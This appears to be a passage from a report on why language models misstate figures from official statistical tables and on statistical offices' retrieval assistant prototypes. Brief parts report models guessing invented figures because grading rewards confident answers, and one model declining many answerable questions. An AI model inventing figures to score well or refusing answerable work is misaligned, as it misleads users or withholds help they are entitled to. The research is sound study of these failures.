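A model can also find the right cell but get the amount wrong. The North's 51.6 means 51,600 people, but the multiplier "thousands" is in the heading. An answer of "51.6 million unemployed" would have the right digits but be a thousand times too large.

In *LIT-RAGBench*, models often wrote "760 million yen" when the correct amount was 7.6 billion. In Japanese, *oku* means a hundred million, so 7.6 billion yen is 76 oku and 760 million is 7.6 oku. Itai and colleagues describe the error as specific to Japanese and class it as a failure to interpret equivalent expressions, separate from table reading. They also marked "500 MB" as wrong when the question asked for gigabytes and the expected answer was 0.5 GB. This error is much milder because the amount is right and the reader can see the unit.

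PDF conversion software sometimes changes a figure before it reaches the model. The Gujarat report prints interest rates of 11.00 and 10.00 per cent, but the software put the decimal points in separate cells, leaving 1100 and 1000. A model that copies 1100 from the converted table will give a rate a hundred times too high. Tamang and colleagues found errors of magnitude in only 11 numeric rows, or 0.09% of the total, but improving how the model reads tables would not fix them.

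Periods cause similar trouble. The US government's fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, so its first quarter is the last quarter of calendar 2025. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) gave models access to a database and asked them 500 questions about company figures. Claude Opus was 5.6 percentage points more accurate for American companies than for foreign ones. Kim and Huang traced the gap to differences in how companies name their fiscal years. Among companies whose year ends in December, accuracy was higher for the foreign ones. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which supplies the database, so they have some interest in showing that its foreign data aren't to blame. Their explanation is still plausible, and it implies that a model can query the wrong period even when it has access to exact stored values.

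A column may also contain running totals. If a company reports cash flow for the first nine months and for the full year, fourth-quarter cash flow is the difference between the two. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers left out the nine-month report and asked for growth in the fourth quarter. The right response is that the information is insufficient, but models tend to calculate annual growth instead, using the columns for the current and prior year.

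Seasonally adjusted figures can differ from raw ones in scale as well as meaning. The official adjusted series for US housing starts is an annual rate, while the raw series is a monthly count, as *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) points out. If builders start 110,000 homes in a month with no seasonal effect, the adjusted figure is about 1.32 million, the number they would start in a year at that pace. A model that reports 1.32 million as the month's total overstates housing starts twelvefold.

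### Why a search for the number succeeds

Checking whether a figure appears in the source catches invented figures fairly well, but it always misses misattributed ones, such as the 4.0% that belonged to the South. Catching those requires comparing the place, period, measure and unit as well as the digits.

Even an invented number may appear in a large table by chance. Rates from 0.0% to 9.9%, given to one decimal place, have 100 possible values. If a table has 200 rates spread randomly over that range, the chance that it contains any particular value is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

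Tamang and colleagues checked whether answers were correct and whether every figure in them appeared in the retrieved text. With a combination of embedding and keyword search, 72.0% of answers passed the appearance test, but only 29.4% were correct. Answers that decline to give a figure may pass automatically, and the system wrongly declined 12 of the 51 questions, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Many of the wrong answers began with a failed search, which the test would not have caught.

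*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misinterpretation from numerical error. In misinterpretation, the model misuses or misrepresents the retrieved material. In the paper's example, it confuses the facts about two defendants and gives a prison sentence for only one of them. Numerical error covers wrong calculations and quantities. For example, the model adds two amounts and reports that a company's liabilities fell by $50 million when they fell by $30 million.

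The researchers used a language model to sort 832 wrong answers to questions about finance, law and medicine. It labelled 178 as misinterpretation, 34 as fabricated content and only 16 as numerical error. This suggests that misreading is a bigger problem than fabrication, but the ratios deserve little weight because the model agreed with human annotators on the type of error only 40.3% of the time. The categories also overlap. Numerical error includes misrepresented numbers, so a misattributed statistic could count as either numerical error or misinterpretation.

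The largest category of errors connected with cutting up documents was "context mismatch" (207 errors), in which a cut separates a definition from the text that depends on it. Leung and colleagues then cut the documents along sentence boundaries and passed more pieces to the model. Context mismatches fell to 78 and total errors to 534. Misinterpretations barely changed, from 178 to 164, so the model was getting more of the right text but was not much better at reading it.

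### When the context is missing

An answer can have the right cell, unit and period and still mislead by leaving out a qualification. In one *LIT-RAGBench* task, models had to extract prices from the rate tables of three meeting-room companies, one of which had additional notes on pricing. A model returned that company's basic fee and ignored the notes.

In *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Official Statistics and AI-Mediated Use*, a Statistics Finland paper available on Statistics Denmark's website, Riitta Piela argues that losing context makes a statistic invalid, even if its value is technically correct. Her example is the question "How has youth unemployment developed in recent years?" To answer it, an assistant has to choose an age group, a definition of unemployment, a time span and a source, and determine whether the figures are comparable over time. A fluent reply can hide all of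 these choices, so the reader gets an official number without knowing what it measures.

It is reasonable to count an omitted footnote as an error when it would change what the reader does with the figure. A stricter standard would make almost every newspaper headline about unemployment an error, since every statistic has footnotes, and nobody wants to read them all in a chat window. For example, a note that the statistical office changed its definition of unemployment in 2024 matters to someone comparing 2023 with 2025, but hardly at all to someone who wants the latest rate.

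An assistant can apply a rule like that only if the notes are in a form software can use. Piela proposes that offices maintain a layer of machine-readable metadata between the user's question and the tables. This layer would connect everyday words to official definitions, record units, populations, quality notes and which series users can compare, and specify when the assistant should ask for clarification or decline to answer. She notes that this needs continuing work from subject experts, and she gives no measurements of its effect.

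The closest measurement comes from *OfficeQA Pro* (Databricks AI Research, 2026), which tested AI agents on almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins, whose tables have nested headings, changing units, long footnotes and later revisions. Agents with access to the bulletins answered 34.1% of 133 difficult questions correctly on average. Converting the bulletins with Databricks' own document parser, which preserves more of their structure, improved scores by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, which would raise a score of 34.1% to about 40%. The questions also required search and calculation, so the result doesn't isolate table reading. Metadata written by the office that produced the figures might help more than structure recovered from a PDF.

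## Altering, inventing or miscalculating a number

A model that has found the right cell still has to write the number, one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the question, the table and the text it has already produced. The system then adds one token to the answer, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

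A program called a tokenizer splits numbers into tokens. Some tokenizers make each digit a separate token, so 51.6 becomes 5, 1, a decimal point and 6. Others have tokens for groups of digits, so the 132 in 132.2 can be a single token. In that case, choosing one wrong token can change all three digits.

Suppose the correct unemployment rate in the North is 6.5%, the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, and the model has written "The unemployment rate in the North was 6." so far. The model might give 5 a probability of 97%, 1 a probability of 2% (because the rate in the previous quarter was 6.1%) and 4 a probability of 1%. A system that draws at random from these probabilities will write a wrong rate about 3 times in 100, twice as 6.1%, a misattributed figure, and once as 6.4%, an altered figure. Always selecting the most probable token prevents these errors, but it doesn't help when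 a wrong digit has the highest probability.

The error is hard to notice in the finished sentence because a wrong digit still produces a valid number. A wrong letter is easier to catch, since it usually produces a misspelling. The error can also spread, because the model bases later tokens on earlier ones. After wrongly writing 6.4%, it may add that the rate rose by 0.3 percentage points from 6.1%, which is consistent with the wrong figure. The model's token probabilities would give some indication of doubt, but the reader sees only the selected tokens.

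### When memory and the table disagree

Some of the figures a model remembers from training differ from those in the table it receives, and both sets influence the next token. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured in *ClashEval* how often models follow a supplied document when it conflicts with their memory. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained an answer.

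The researchers also planted wrong answers in the documents. For doses, records and news, they multiplied the true number by factors between 0.1 and 10. This gave them cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model's memory was right:

| Model (2024 versions) | Only document right: followed it | Only document right: kept own answer | Only document right: gave neither | Only memory right: followed the document |
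|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% | 52.9% |

A statistical office usually wants the model to follow the document, because the published table is the authority. The last column, where the document is wrong, therefore matters less to it than the others. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models in this study failed to give the document's answer in about 10% to 21% of cases. People often cite the study for the finding that models abandon a correct answer more than 60% of the time, but that finding is from the last column and holds for only two of the six models.

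The models gave their answer from memory in only 4% to 7% of cases. For five of the six models, answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the document were more common. Some of these may have been refusals, but others were new numbers. In one test, GPT-4o's answer from memory was 1975 and the altered document gave 1987, but the model answered 1977.

The models found numbers harder than names. When given the correct document, they correctly answered 92.5% to 99.5% of questions about names, but only 60% to 86% of those about drug doses and 52% to 95% of those about Olympic records, which the researchers took from Wikipedia tables. Adding four related documents to the correct one reduced Claude Opus's overall accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 94.1% to 92.2%.

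Models were less likely to use a document's value when it was far from the answer they gave without the document. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. The correct answer in the source was 30 mg. The model used the document's value when it was 30 or a false 45, but it still answered 20 when the document gave 3, 12 or 300.

This is useful when the document contains a misprint, but it could cause errors with real statistics. A model will probably accept a routine revision, which changes a figure by a few per cent. A sudden jump in unemployment at the start of a recession is riskier, because the correct figure may be far from anything the model remembers. Wu and colleagues didn't test true but surprising values separately, so these predictions are inferred from how the models treated false ones.

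The researchers tested a way to make models more sceptical of documents. It compared the model's answers with and without the document and kept the more probable one, after adjusting for the different probability scales. GPT-4o's accuracy on a mixture of right and wrong documents rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. That increase makes the method a poor choice for an office whose tables are nearly always right. A strict instruction to use only the document suits such an office better. In the researchers' tests, it made GPT-4 follow the document more often than a looser instruction did.

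Later models follow documents even more readily, at least for facts about people and creative works. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, each with a sentence stating a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, Claude's rate fell to 85.1% and GPT-5.5's to 84.0%. The models were least likely to follow the false sentence when it contradicted a well-known fact.

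An assistant that answers from memory and searches only after the user questions the figure may therefore keep its first answer. Searching before it answers avoids this.

Supplied text may correct a model's errors less often for statistics than for film directors. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, reports that supplied text is least effective at correcting facts that change over time or that people dispute. Most official statistics change at least once a year. The effect is modest, though, since Jeripity Venkata gives the underlying correlation a magnitude of 0.27.

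Models may also treat structured data differently from prose. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced whole blocks of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with substitute data. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lowered the models' scores by only 0.068 compared with giving them no data, and two of the six models showed no suppression of memory. The models may have relied on memory more than they would have with a written passage, or they may have remembered few of the answers to begin with, leaving their scores little room to fall. Neither this experiment nor ClashEval used statistical tables, and the paper warns against comparing their results, because 0.068 is a change in score and ClashEval's 60% is a share of answers.

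### A preference for small digits

In many collections of real-world numbers, more numbers start with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the share that start with digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They wanted to know whether models learn this pattern and write small digits where those digits are wrong.

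They gave six openly available models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 examples of each. Across the correct answers, every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often, so an unbiased model would use each one 10% of the time. Mistral-7B often used 1 more than 12% of the time, and it used 8 and 9 too rarely. When its answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be a small one. (The researchers couldn't run this second analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, because its tokenizer groups digits together.)

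Some of the errors were in copying a number, not in calculating. Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list ending in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26. The model gave the last number as 1.81, but it handled a list ending in 1.05 correctly. In another example, a model restated an equation before solving it and changed 14,100 to 14,110. A statistical office should worry about this kind of altered figure, because the right number was in the input and the model only had to repeat it.

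To check whether the bias causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of the network's units that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. Across four models and four kinds of problem, this corrected between 0.2% and 5% of all answers. It also made some correct answers wrong, so the net change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3.

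Digit bias therefore seems to be a real but minor cause of wrong numbers. The models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the study didn't test table lookup. If the bias carries over to tables, altered figures will tend to be too low, so the errors in a large set of answers won't cancel out.

### Guessing when the table has no answer

The fictional table doesn't cover youth unemployment, so a model that answers 14.2% to the question about it is guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute guesses like this to both how models learn and how developers grade them.

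The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. Someone who has never come across a person's birthday can't work it out from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that generating only true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and in which the model counts a statement as valid if it gives it a high enough probability. If the model misclassifies a share *m* of the statements, then its rate of generating errors is at least

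2*m* − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. (A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%.)

An unemployment rate between 0.0% and 9.9% has 100 possible values. One is right and 99 are wrong, and "I don't know" is also acceptable, so V/E is 2/99, or about 0.02. Suppose a model gives all 100 values the same probability. None passes the threshold, so the model rejects every statement, true or false, and misclassifies half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 0.02 = 98%. The real error rate is 99%, since the model gives the right value once in 100 attempts.

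A related rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A small region's unemployment rate is like a birthday in that it can't be derived from a rule and may appear in only one PDF.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. The second part of the argument explains why guessing survives this training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine used this scoring, while the tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know".

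Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. With a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess then earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would earn 0.05 − 0.95 × 9 = −8.5 points, so the model does better to decline. A statistical office can grade its own assistant this way whatever the rest of the industry does.

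Human preferences may also encourage models to invent figures. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, so a plausible invented answer can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance.

This account explains a lot, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the problem grading causes. Some models also make the opposite error. Claude Sonnet 4 declined many answerable questions in the tests by Itai and colleagues. The theory covers models that search, since a search that finds nothing useful can leave a model just as uncertain, but Kalai and colleagues don't test what a model does when it receives a table without the answer.

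Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of it for every possible input, which would leave developers to manage and disclose the problem. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Their reply is more relevant than the proof to a statistical assistant, because the assistant doesn't have to answer every possible question. An office can accept some unnecessary refusals in exchange for fewer invented figures.

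### What models remember of official statistics

When a model guesses a figure, it usually draws on what it learned in training. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) tested this recall in *NaijaFacts* with 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as fertility rates. They asked each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria, and gave the models no search tool or documents.

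The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly in English but only 28% or 29% of the Nigerian ones. No model scored above 31% on the Nigerian questions in any language. Those scores were low even in English, so the main difficulty was that the models didn't have the figures.

The researchers suspect this is because the figures are in PDF tables, while training text is mostly ordinary prose. The results of a larger test, which covered all 54 African countries, fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 98% of the questions about politics and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about statistics.

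An assistant that falls back on memory is therefore unreliable everywhere, and much worse for some countries than others. Even the strongest models would miss between a fifth and a third of figures like the British and American ones in this test, and about 70% of those like the Nigerian ones. The share of invented figures may be lower, because the graders counted refusals as wrong. But the instructions asked for only the answer, which doesn't encourage a model to express doubt.

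Afolabi and colleagues suggest retrieval from official tables as the remedy but didn't test it, so these scores are not error rates for retrieval-augmented generation. A model that can answer almost nothing about Nigerian fertility from memory could still copy the rate correctly from a table. It might even copy it more reliably than a British figure, since Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document more often when they are less confident in their own answer. With British figures, the danger is that a remembered figure from an older edition may be close enough to the current one to look right.

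### Calculating from the right cells

Many questions about statistics ask for a number that isn't in any cell. "How much did unemployment rise in the North?" has at least three correct answers in the fictional table:

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 − 6.1 | 0.4 percentage points | Rise in the North's unemployment rate |
| (6.5 − 6.1) / 6.1 | 6.6% | The same rise, relative to the earlier rate |
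| (51.6 − 48.2) / 48.2 | 7.1% | Rise in the number of unemployed people |
| (6.5 + 4.0) / 2 | 5.25% | Simple average of the two regional rates |

An answer that the North's unemployment rate "rose by 0.4%" would be wrong, because 0.4% of 6.1% is only about 0.02 percentage points. The 6.6% in the second row is correct for the rise in the rate, but the same figure appeared earlier as a miscalculated rise in the number of unemployed people. A reader can't tell from the figure alone which rise the model calculated.

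Rounding makes some derived figures less certain than they look. A published rate of 6.1% could be anything from 6.05% to 6.15%, and a rate of 6.5% anything from 6.45% to 6.55%, so the relative rise could be as low as 4.9% or as high as 8.3%. The 7.1% is much less uncertain, with a range of 6.8% to 7.3%, because the counts have more digits.

The last row contains the most serious mistake. The national unemployment rate in the second quarter is 4.7%, not 5.25%. The 5.25% is a simple average, which treats the two regions as the same size, but the South's labour force (everyone who is working or looking for work) is much larger. Dividing each region's unemployed by its rate gives a labour force of about 794,000 in the North and 1,995,000 in the South. Of these roughly 2,789,000 people, 131,400 are unemployed, or 4.7%.

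A model can also choose the right calculation and get the arithmetic wrong. People usually add from right to left to carry digits, but a model writes its answer from left to right. In 51.6 + 79.8, the tens digits add up to 12, but the answer starts with 13 because the digits to their right carry a 1. A model that answers immediately has to account for this carry before it writes the first digits. Writing out the intermediate steps makes this easier, but the model can alter a digit at any step.

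*ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of failed arithmetic. The question asked for the average standard error of a product's sales over months 1 to 18, and the table had values for only the last 14 months. An earlier system, GraphOTTER, retrieved all 14 values correctly and identified averaging as the required operation. The language model then gave their sum as 48,154 instead of about 51,596. Dividing by 14 gave 3,439.61 instead of 3,685.45, an error of nearly 7%. A second system listed the values step by step and also got the sum wrong, at 47,596.

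Strich and colleagues also found many arithmetic mistakes among the errors Llama made when it had the right passage, so this isn't an isolated result. But GraphOTTER used DeepSeek-V3, a model from early 2025, and a current model might well add 14 numbers correctly.

### What running code fixes

Guo and colleagues' system, ASTRA, got the average right by having the model write a short program and then running it. A program that reads the values directly from the table also avoids copying errors. The model can still alter a digit if it types the values into the program.

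ASTRA converts a table into a tree, with each value under its headings. It can then answer either by having the model read parts of the tree as text or by running code on the tree. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables from statistical reports and Wikipedia, reading the text gave 82.2% correct answers and running code gave 89.3%, or about two-fifths fewer errors. But on a set of irregular, spreadsheet-like tables, code did worse, with 75.3% against 79.8%. Using another model to choose between the two answers gave 90.1% on the first set and 81.9% on the second.

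The researchers reviewed 60 failures. In the largest group, 22, the model assumed the wrong table structure, mainly when using code. In other failures, it selected a total when the question asked for one of its components. Another 12 were errors of arithmetic or logic, mostly with the text method. Some programs also made such errors, adding values instead of averaging them or treating "1,000" as text instead of a number. The sample deliberately included equal numbers of cases where text failed, code failed and both failed, so these counts don't show how common each error is overall.

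Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TabTracer*, tested a system that works in smaller steps. At each step, the model can select columns, filter rows, or write and run code. The system checks the resulting table and can go back and try another route. The researchers tested it on questions that require calculation from two older collections, CRT and WikiTQ, and compared it with methods that only prompt the model:

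| Model | CRT: best prompt | CRT: TabTracer | WikiTQ: best prompt | WikiTQ: TabTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 28.4% | 57.4% | 68.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.2% | 53.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% | 56.4% | 82.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.1% | 55.5% | 81.5% | 82.5% |

The gains on CRT are large, but it has only 204 such questions. On WikiTQ, which has 2,229, the gains are small except for the model with its reasoning turned off, and a competing system, Table-Critic, beat TabTracer with Qwen3-32B by 83.9% to 82.8%. The models are also older and weaker than today's best. Still, TabTracer got more than 40% of the CRT questions wrong even though it can run code, so accurate arithmetic was not enough.

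Luo and colleagues also removed one tool at a time and tested the system on all 728 CRT questions. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 percentage points without column selection and by 2 to 4 points without code. This comparison understates the value of code, because only 28% of the questions require explicit calculation. If the whole loss came from those questions, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 7 to 14 points. Even so, choosing the right data seems to matter at least as much as calculating correctly.

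Running code ensures that a calculation is carried out correctly, but the model can still write the wrong calculation. A program will return 5.25%, the average of the two regional rates, as reliably as the correct 4.7%. In the ASTRA example, a program that treated the four empty months as zeros would divide by 18 and return about 2,866 instead of 3,685. Official tables have many cells with a symbol in place of a number, and a program that reads those symbols as zeros would make the same mistake.

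Sometimes an assistant should not calculate a figure. Statistics Canada withheld the Nova Scotia maple figure as too unreliable and marked its cell with an F. A program could still work out the figure by subtraction, and its arithmetic would be correct. An assistant can respect the agency's decision only if the model or the program takes the F into account.

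## Assistants that show the source instead of restating it

The simplest way to avoid wrong digits is to have the assistant find the right table without restating its figures, so that the reader takes the number from the statistical office's own page. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the 41 organisations in a 2024 survey were interested in using AI for searching and publishing data.

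### From a link to a free answer

Designs differ in how much they let the model write. For each design, the table below shows which of the five kinds of error the reply can still contain if the search has found the right document.

| What the assistant returns | Misattributed | Altered | Invented | Miscalculated | Stripped of context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the table | No | No | No | No | No |
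| The name of a data series | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| A passage that a program prints word for word | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| A summary with a citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A free answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A link is the safest reply because it contains no figures, and the page it opens has the footnotes. The program should take the address from its search results, since a model can also make mistakes when it writes out a web address.

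A data series is one set of figures over time, such as Germany's annual inflation rate for each month. The European Central Bank identifies this series as ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR, a code that specifies consumer prices, monthly data, Germany, no seasonal adjustment, all items and the annual rate of change. If the assistant names the series, the reader only has to find the date. But if the assistant picks the series for the monthly rate of change, the reader will find a real figure for the wrong measure. Showing the series' full title gives the reader a chance to notice the mistake.

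A quoted passage gives the reader a number, but a model that generates the quotation token by token can change a digit. The digits can't change if the model only selects the passage and a program prints the stored text.

The quotation can still mislead if the stored text has lost its labels. ONS Data Science Campus' *Documents and ingestion* gives an example from Kenya's price bulletin for March 2026, where the software extracts one row as "Total", 100.0000, 0.5 and 4.4. The heading that identifies 4.4 as annual inflation is missing, so a reader could easily take the 0.5 instead.

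Another example, in ONS Data Science Campus' *Ingesting and Processing PDFs* (2026), is worse. The extracted text lists the years in the order 2023, 2024, 2022, 2021, 2020 and the inflation rates in the order 7.7, 7.7, 4.5, 6.1, 5.4. Anyone who matches the two lists by position will conclude that inflation was 7.7% in 2024 and 4.5% in 2022, when it was the reverse. A word-for-word quotation would reproduce the misordered text, so quoting is only safe if the text was extracted correctly.

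If an assistant writes a summary with a citation, the model is writing the figures again, so all five errors can recur. The citation helps only if readers open the source and compare the labels as well as the digits, because a misattributed figure appears there too.

A free-form answer can contain the same errors, and it usually gives the reader less to check it against. The Market Research Society report found that all the chatbots in the trial about Britain's 1973 GDP sounded authoritative, whether or not their figures were right.

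### Prototypes in Britain, Kenya, France and Canada

Several statistical bodies have built assistants that search their own publications or data:

| Assistant | Organisation | Reported status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatsChat | ONS, Britain | Experimental, with public code for research | 2023 |
| StatsChat for Kenya | ONS and Kenya National Bureau of Statistics | Prototype, not ready for production | Spring 2026 |
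| Website assistant | Insee, France | Experimental | October 2025 |
| IntelliStatCan | Statistics Canada | Agency still exploring AI for data search | March 2026 |
| Data portal assistant | ECB | Proof of concept, with an internal trial planned | February 2025 |

None of these reports describes a public launch. Some are old enough that the assistant they cover may have opened to the public by late 2026, but on this evidence all five assistants should count as prototypes.

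The ONS Data Science Campus's *Using large language models (LLMs) to improve website search experience with StatsChat* describes StatsChat, which ONS built to improve its website search. It works like the Kenyan version but searches the site's own publications since 2016, in pieces of about 1,000 characters. Flan-T5-Large, an open model from Google, then writes a short answer, which the user sees along with search results that link to the relevant sections.

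StatsChat's developers prompt the model to answer in paraphrased sentences, so it produces a summary with a citation, and all five errors are possible. They describe the model's role as very limited because it only has to find and retrieve the right part of a bulletin, but this restriction is an instruction that the model may fail to follow. A program that could print only stored sentences would enforce it.

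In one of the developers' examples, someone asked how many people had watched the King's coronation, and StatsChat replied that around 6 in 10 (59%) "reported watching (or planning to watch)" it on TV. The wording matters because a paraphrase such as "59% of people watched the coronation" would have the right number but would count people who only planned to watch as viewers. StatsChat did less well on broad questions such as "are we in recession?"

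The developers found that StatsChat's search was clearly better than the website's at picking out relevant sections. They published no error rate for the written answers and had not finished testing for hallucinations, so their evidence is about how well StatsChat finds the source. The code's documentation, ONS Data Science Campus' *statschat app*, mentions an evaluation on a small number of questions.

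The same is true of the Kenyan version. The Office for National Statistics' *2024/2025 Project Annual Review* (2025) reports that tests showed the prototype could direct users to relevant content. That would be enough if the assistant only returned links, but it also writes an answer. In April 2026, Data Science Campus still said the system needed evaluation before any rollout. Data Science Campus also recommends caution when the latest figure matters a great deal, which rules out many questions people bring to a statistical office.

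Insee, the French statistical institute, left tables out of its assistant. Insee's *Challenges and insights in developing and evaluating RAG assistants* (2025) explains that the developers found tables hard to split and interpret, so they prioritized the text of web pages. The assistant searches pieces of around 1,100 tokens, passes the best ones to a model from the French company Mistral, and returns an answer with its sources.

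Without tables, the model can't read the wrong column. But most official figures never appear in a sentence, so when asked for one of those, the assistant has to decline, send the user elsewhere or guess. It can also still misattribute a figure by presenting an old one as current. Early users mostly liked the assistant, but their main complaint was that it retrieved outdated papers.

Insee's evaluation plan is broader than ONS's. It measures whether the search finds the right page, how often the answer contains invented references or facts, and whether the answer is satisfactory given the sources. If an answer reports the 2024 unemployment rate as the rate for 2025, the figure is real, so the error might not be counted as an invention. It would show up in the satisfaction measure only if the grader checked the date.

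The test set was also small, with 62 questions from experts. A model that gets 2% of answers wrong has a 29% chance of answering all 62 without an error (0.98^62). A later conference abstract, *Challenges and Insights in Developing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented Generation Agent* (2025), describes taking real users' questions, comparing the assistant's answers with experts' answers, and using a language model as an additional judge. This could check the figures themselves, but the abstract gives no results.

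Statistics Canada's assistant is IntelliStatCan. In February and March 2026 the agency consulted people who look for its data through search engines and AI tools. In the consultation notice, Statistics Canada (2026) says it is exploring ways to improve search, possibly with AI, and lists the results as pending. The notice doesn't mention IntelliStatCan, so it is no evidence of how well the assistant finds tables or reports figures. The closest Canadian evidence remains the live-chat experiment by Lu and colleagues, whose search models seldom ranked the right table first. Those models are several years old, but a link to a table is still useful only if the search finds the right one.

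### The ECB's data portal assistant

The ECB's prototype has the most detailed published test of the five. Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal*, describe a chain of steps, several of which use GPT-4o. If a user asks in 2025, "What was the inflation in Germany and Italy last year?", the assistant does the following:

1. It rewrites the question in more precise terms, as "Inflation rate in Germany and Italy in 2024".
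2. It splits this into one question about Germany and one about Italy.
3. It compares each question with descriptions of the portal's 1,000 or so most popular series. If these don't yield a good answer, it searches a larger set of about 300,000, roughly a tenth of the portal.
4. It looks up the full description of each series it has found.
5. The model fills in the series codes and dates in a fixed database query, and the database returns the values.
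6. The model writes a reply from the descriptions and values.
7. Another call to the model, the "judge", rates how well the reply answers the question.

The assistant shows the user the names and descriptions of the series, links to the portal, the values in a table or chart, and five more series that might be relevant.

If the judge rates a reply poorly, the assistant replaces it with one that points to datasets but contains no values. If the judge rejects that too, the assistant tells the user it couldn't find suitable data. This is a sensible way to combine the designs, because a user who can't have a reliable number may still get a useful link. However, the judge rates relevance and completeness, so it may well accept a relevant reply with one altered digit.

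The researchers tested the assistant on 525 questions, with expected answers from ECB experts. Of these, 284 asked for values, 160 asked where to find data, and 81 were off-topic. The table shows how often the right item was among the top five results:

| Type of question | Right dataset | Right series |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a value | 93.3% | 88.0% |
| Asks where to find data | 61.9% | 57.5% |
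| Both types together | 82.0% | 77.0% |

(The last row comes from the researchers' slides and fits the two rows above it. The paper gives slightly higher totals, 86.5% and 79.2%.)

The right series came first only 55.3% of the time, which is a strong argument for showing several candidates. An assistant that reported a value from the top series would use the wrong series for nearly half of these questions, while a user choosing from five titles can often spot the right one. The ECB assistant's model reorders the results before replying, so its replies may put the right series first more often than that.

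The researchers also report a "value accuracy", which, despite its name, measures whether the database query used the right series and dates. Whenever the series was right, the dates were right too, so the database returned the correct values. But the model then writes the reply, and value accuracy doesn't measure whether it reproduces those values correctly. The researchers list inventing data and giving wrong numbers among the possible hallucinations, but they were still checking replies for these by hand when they wrote the paper, so the published results don't cover errors introduced in the reply.

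Some developers report accuracy for the data an assistant returns. America's DataHub Consortium's *AI Chatbot* (2026) reports 100% accuracy for a prototype that answers questions about US federal statistics. It doesn't give the number of questions or explain what counted as correct, so readers can't judge how meaningful the result is.

### When the assistant declines

However much an assistant writes, it also needs to be able to decline when the table doesn't contain the answer, preferably with a link to a table that does.

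An assistant can fail here by answering a question it should have declined, or by declining one it could have answered. The two error rates need to be measured separately, because a developer can eliminate the first error by making the assistant decline every question, or the second by making it decline none.
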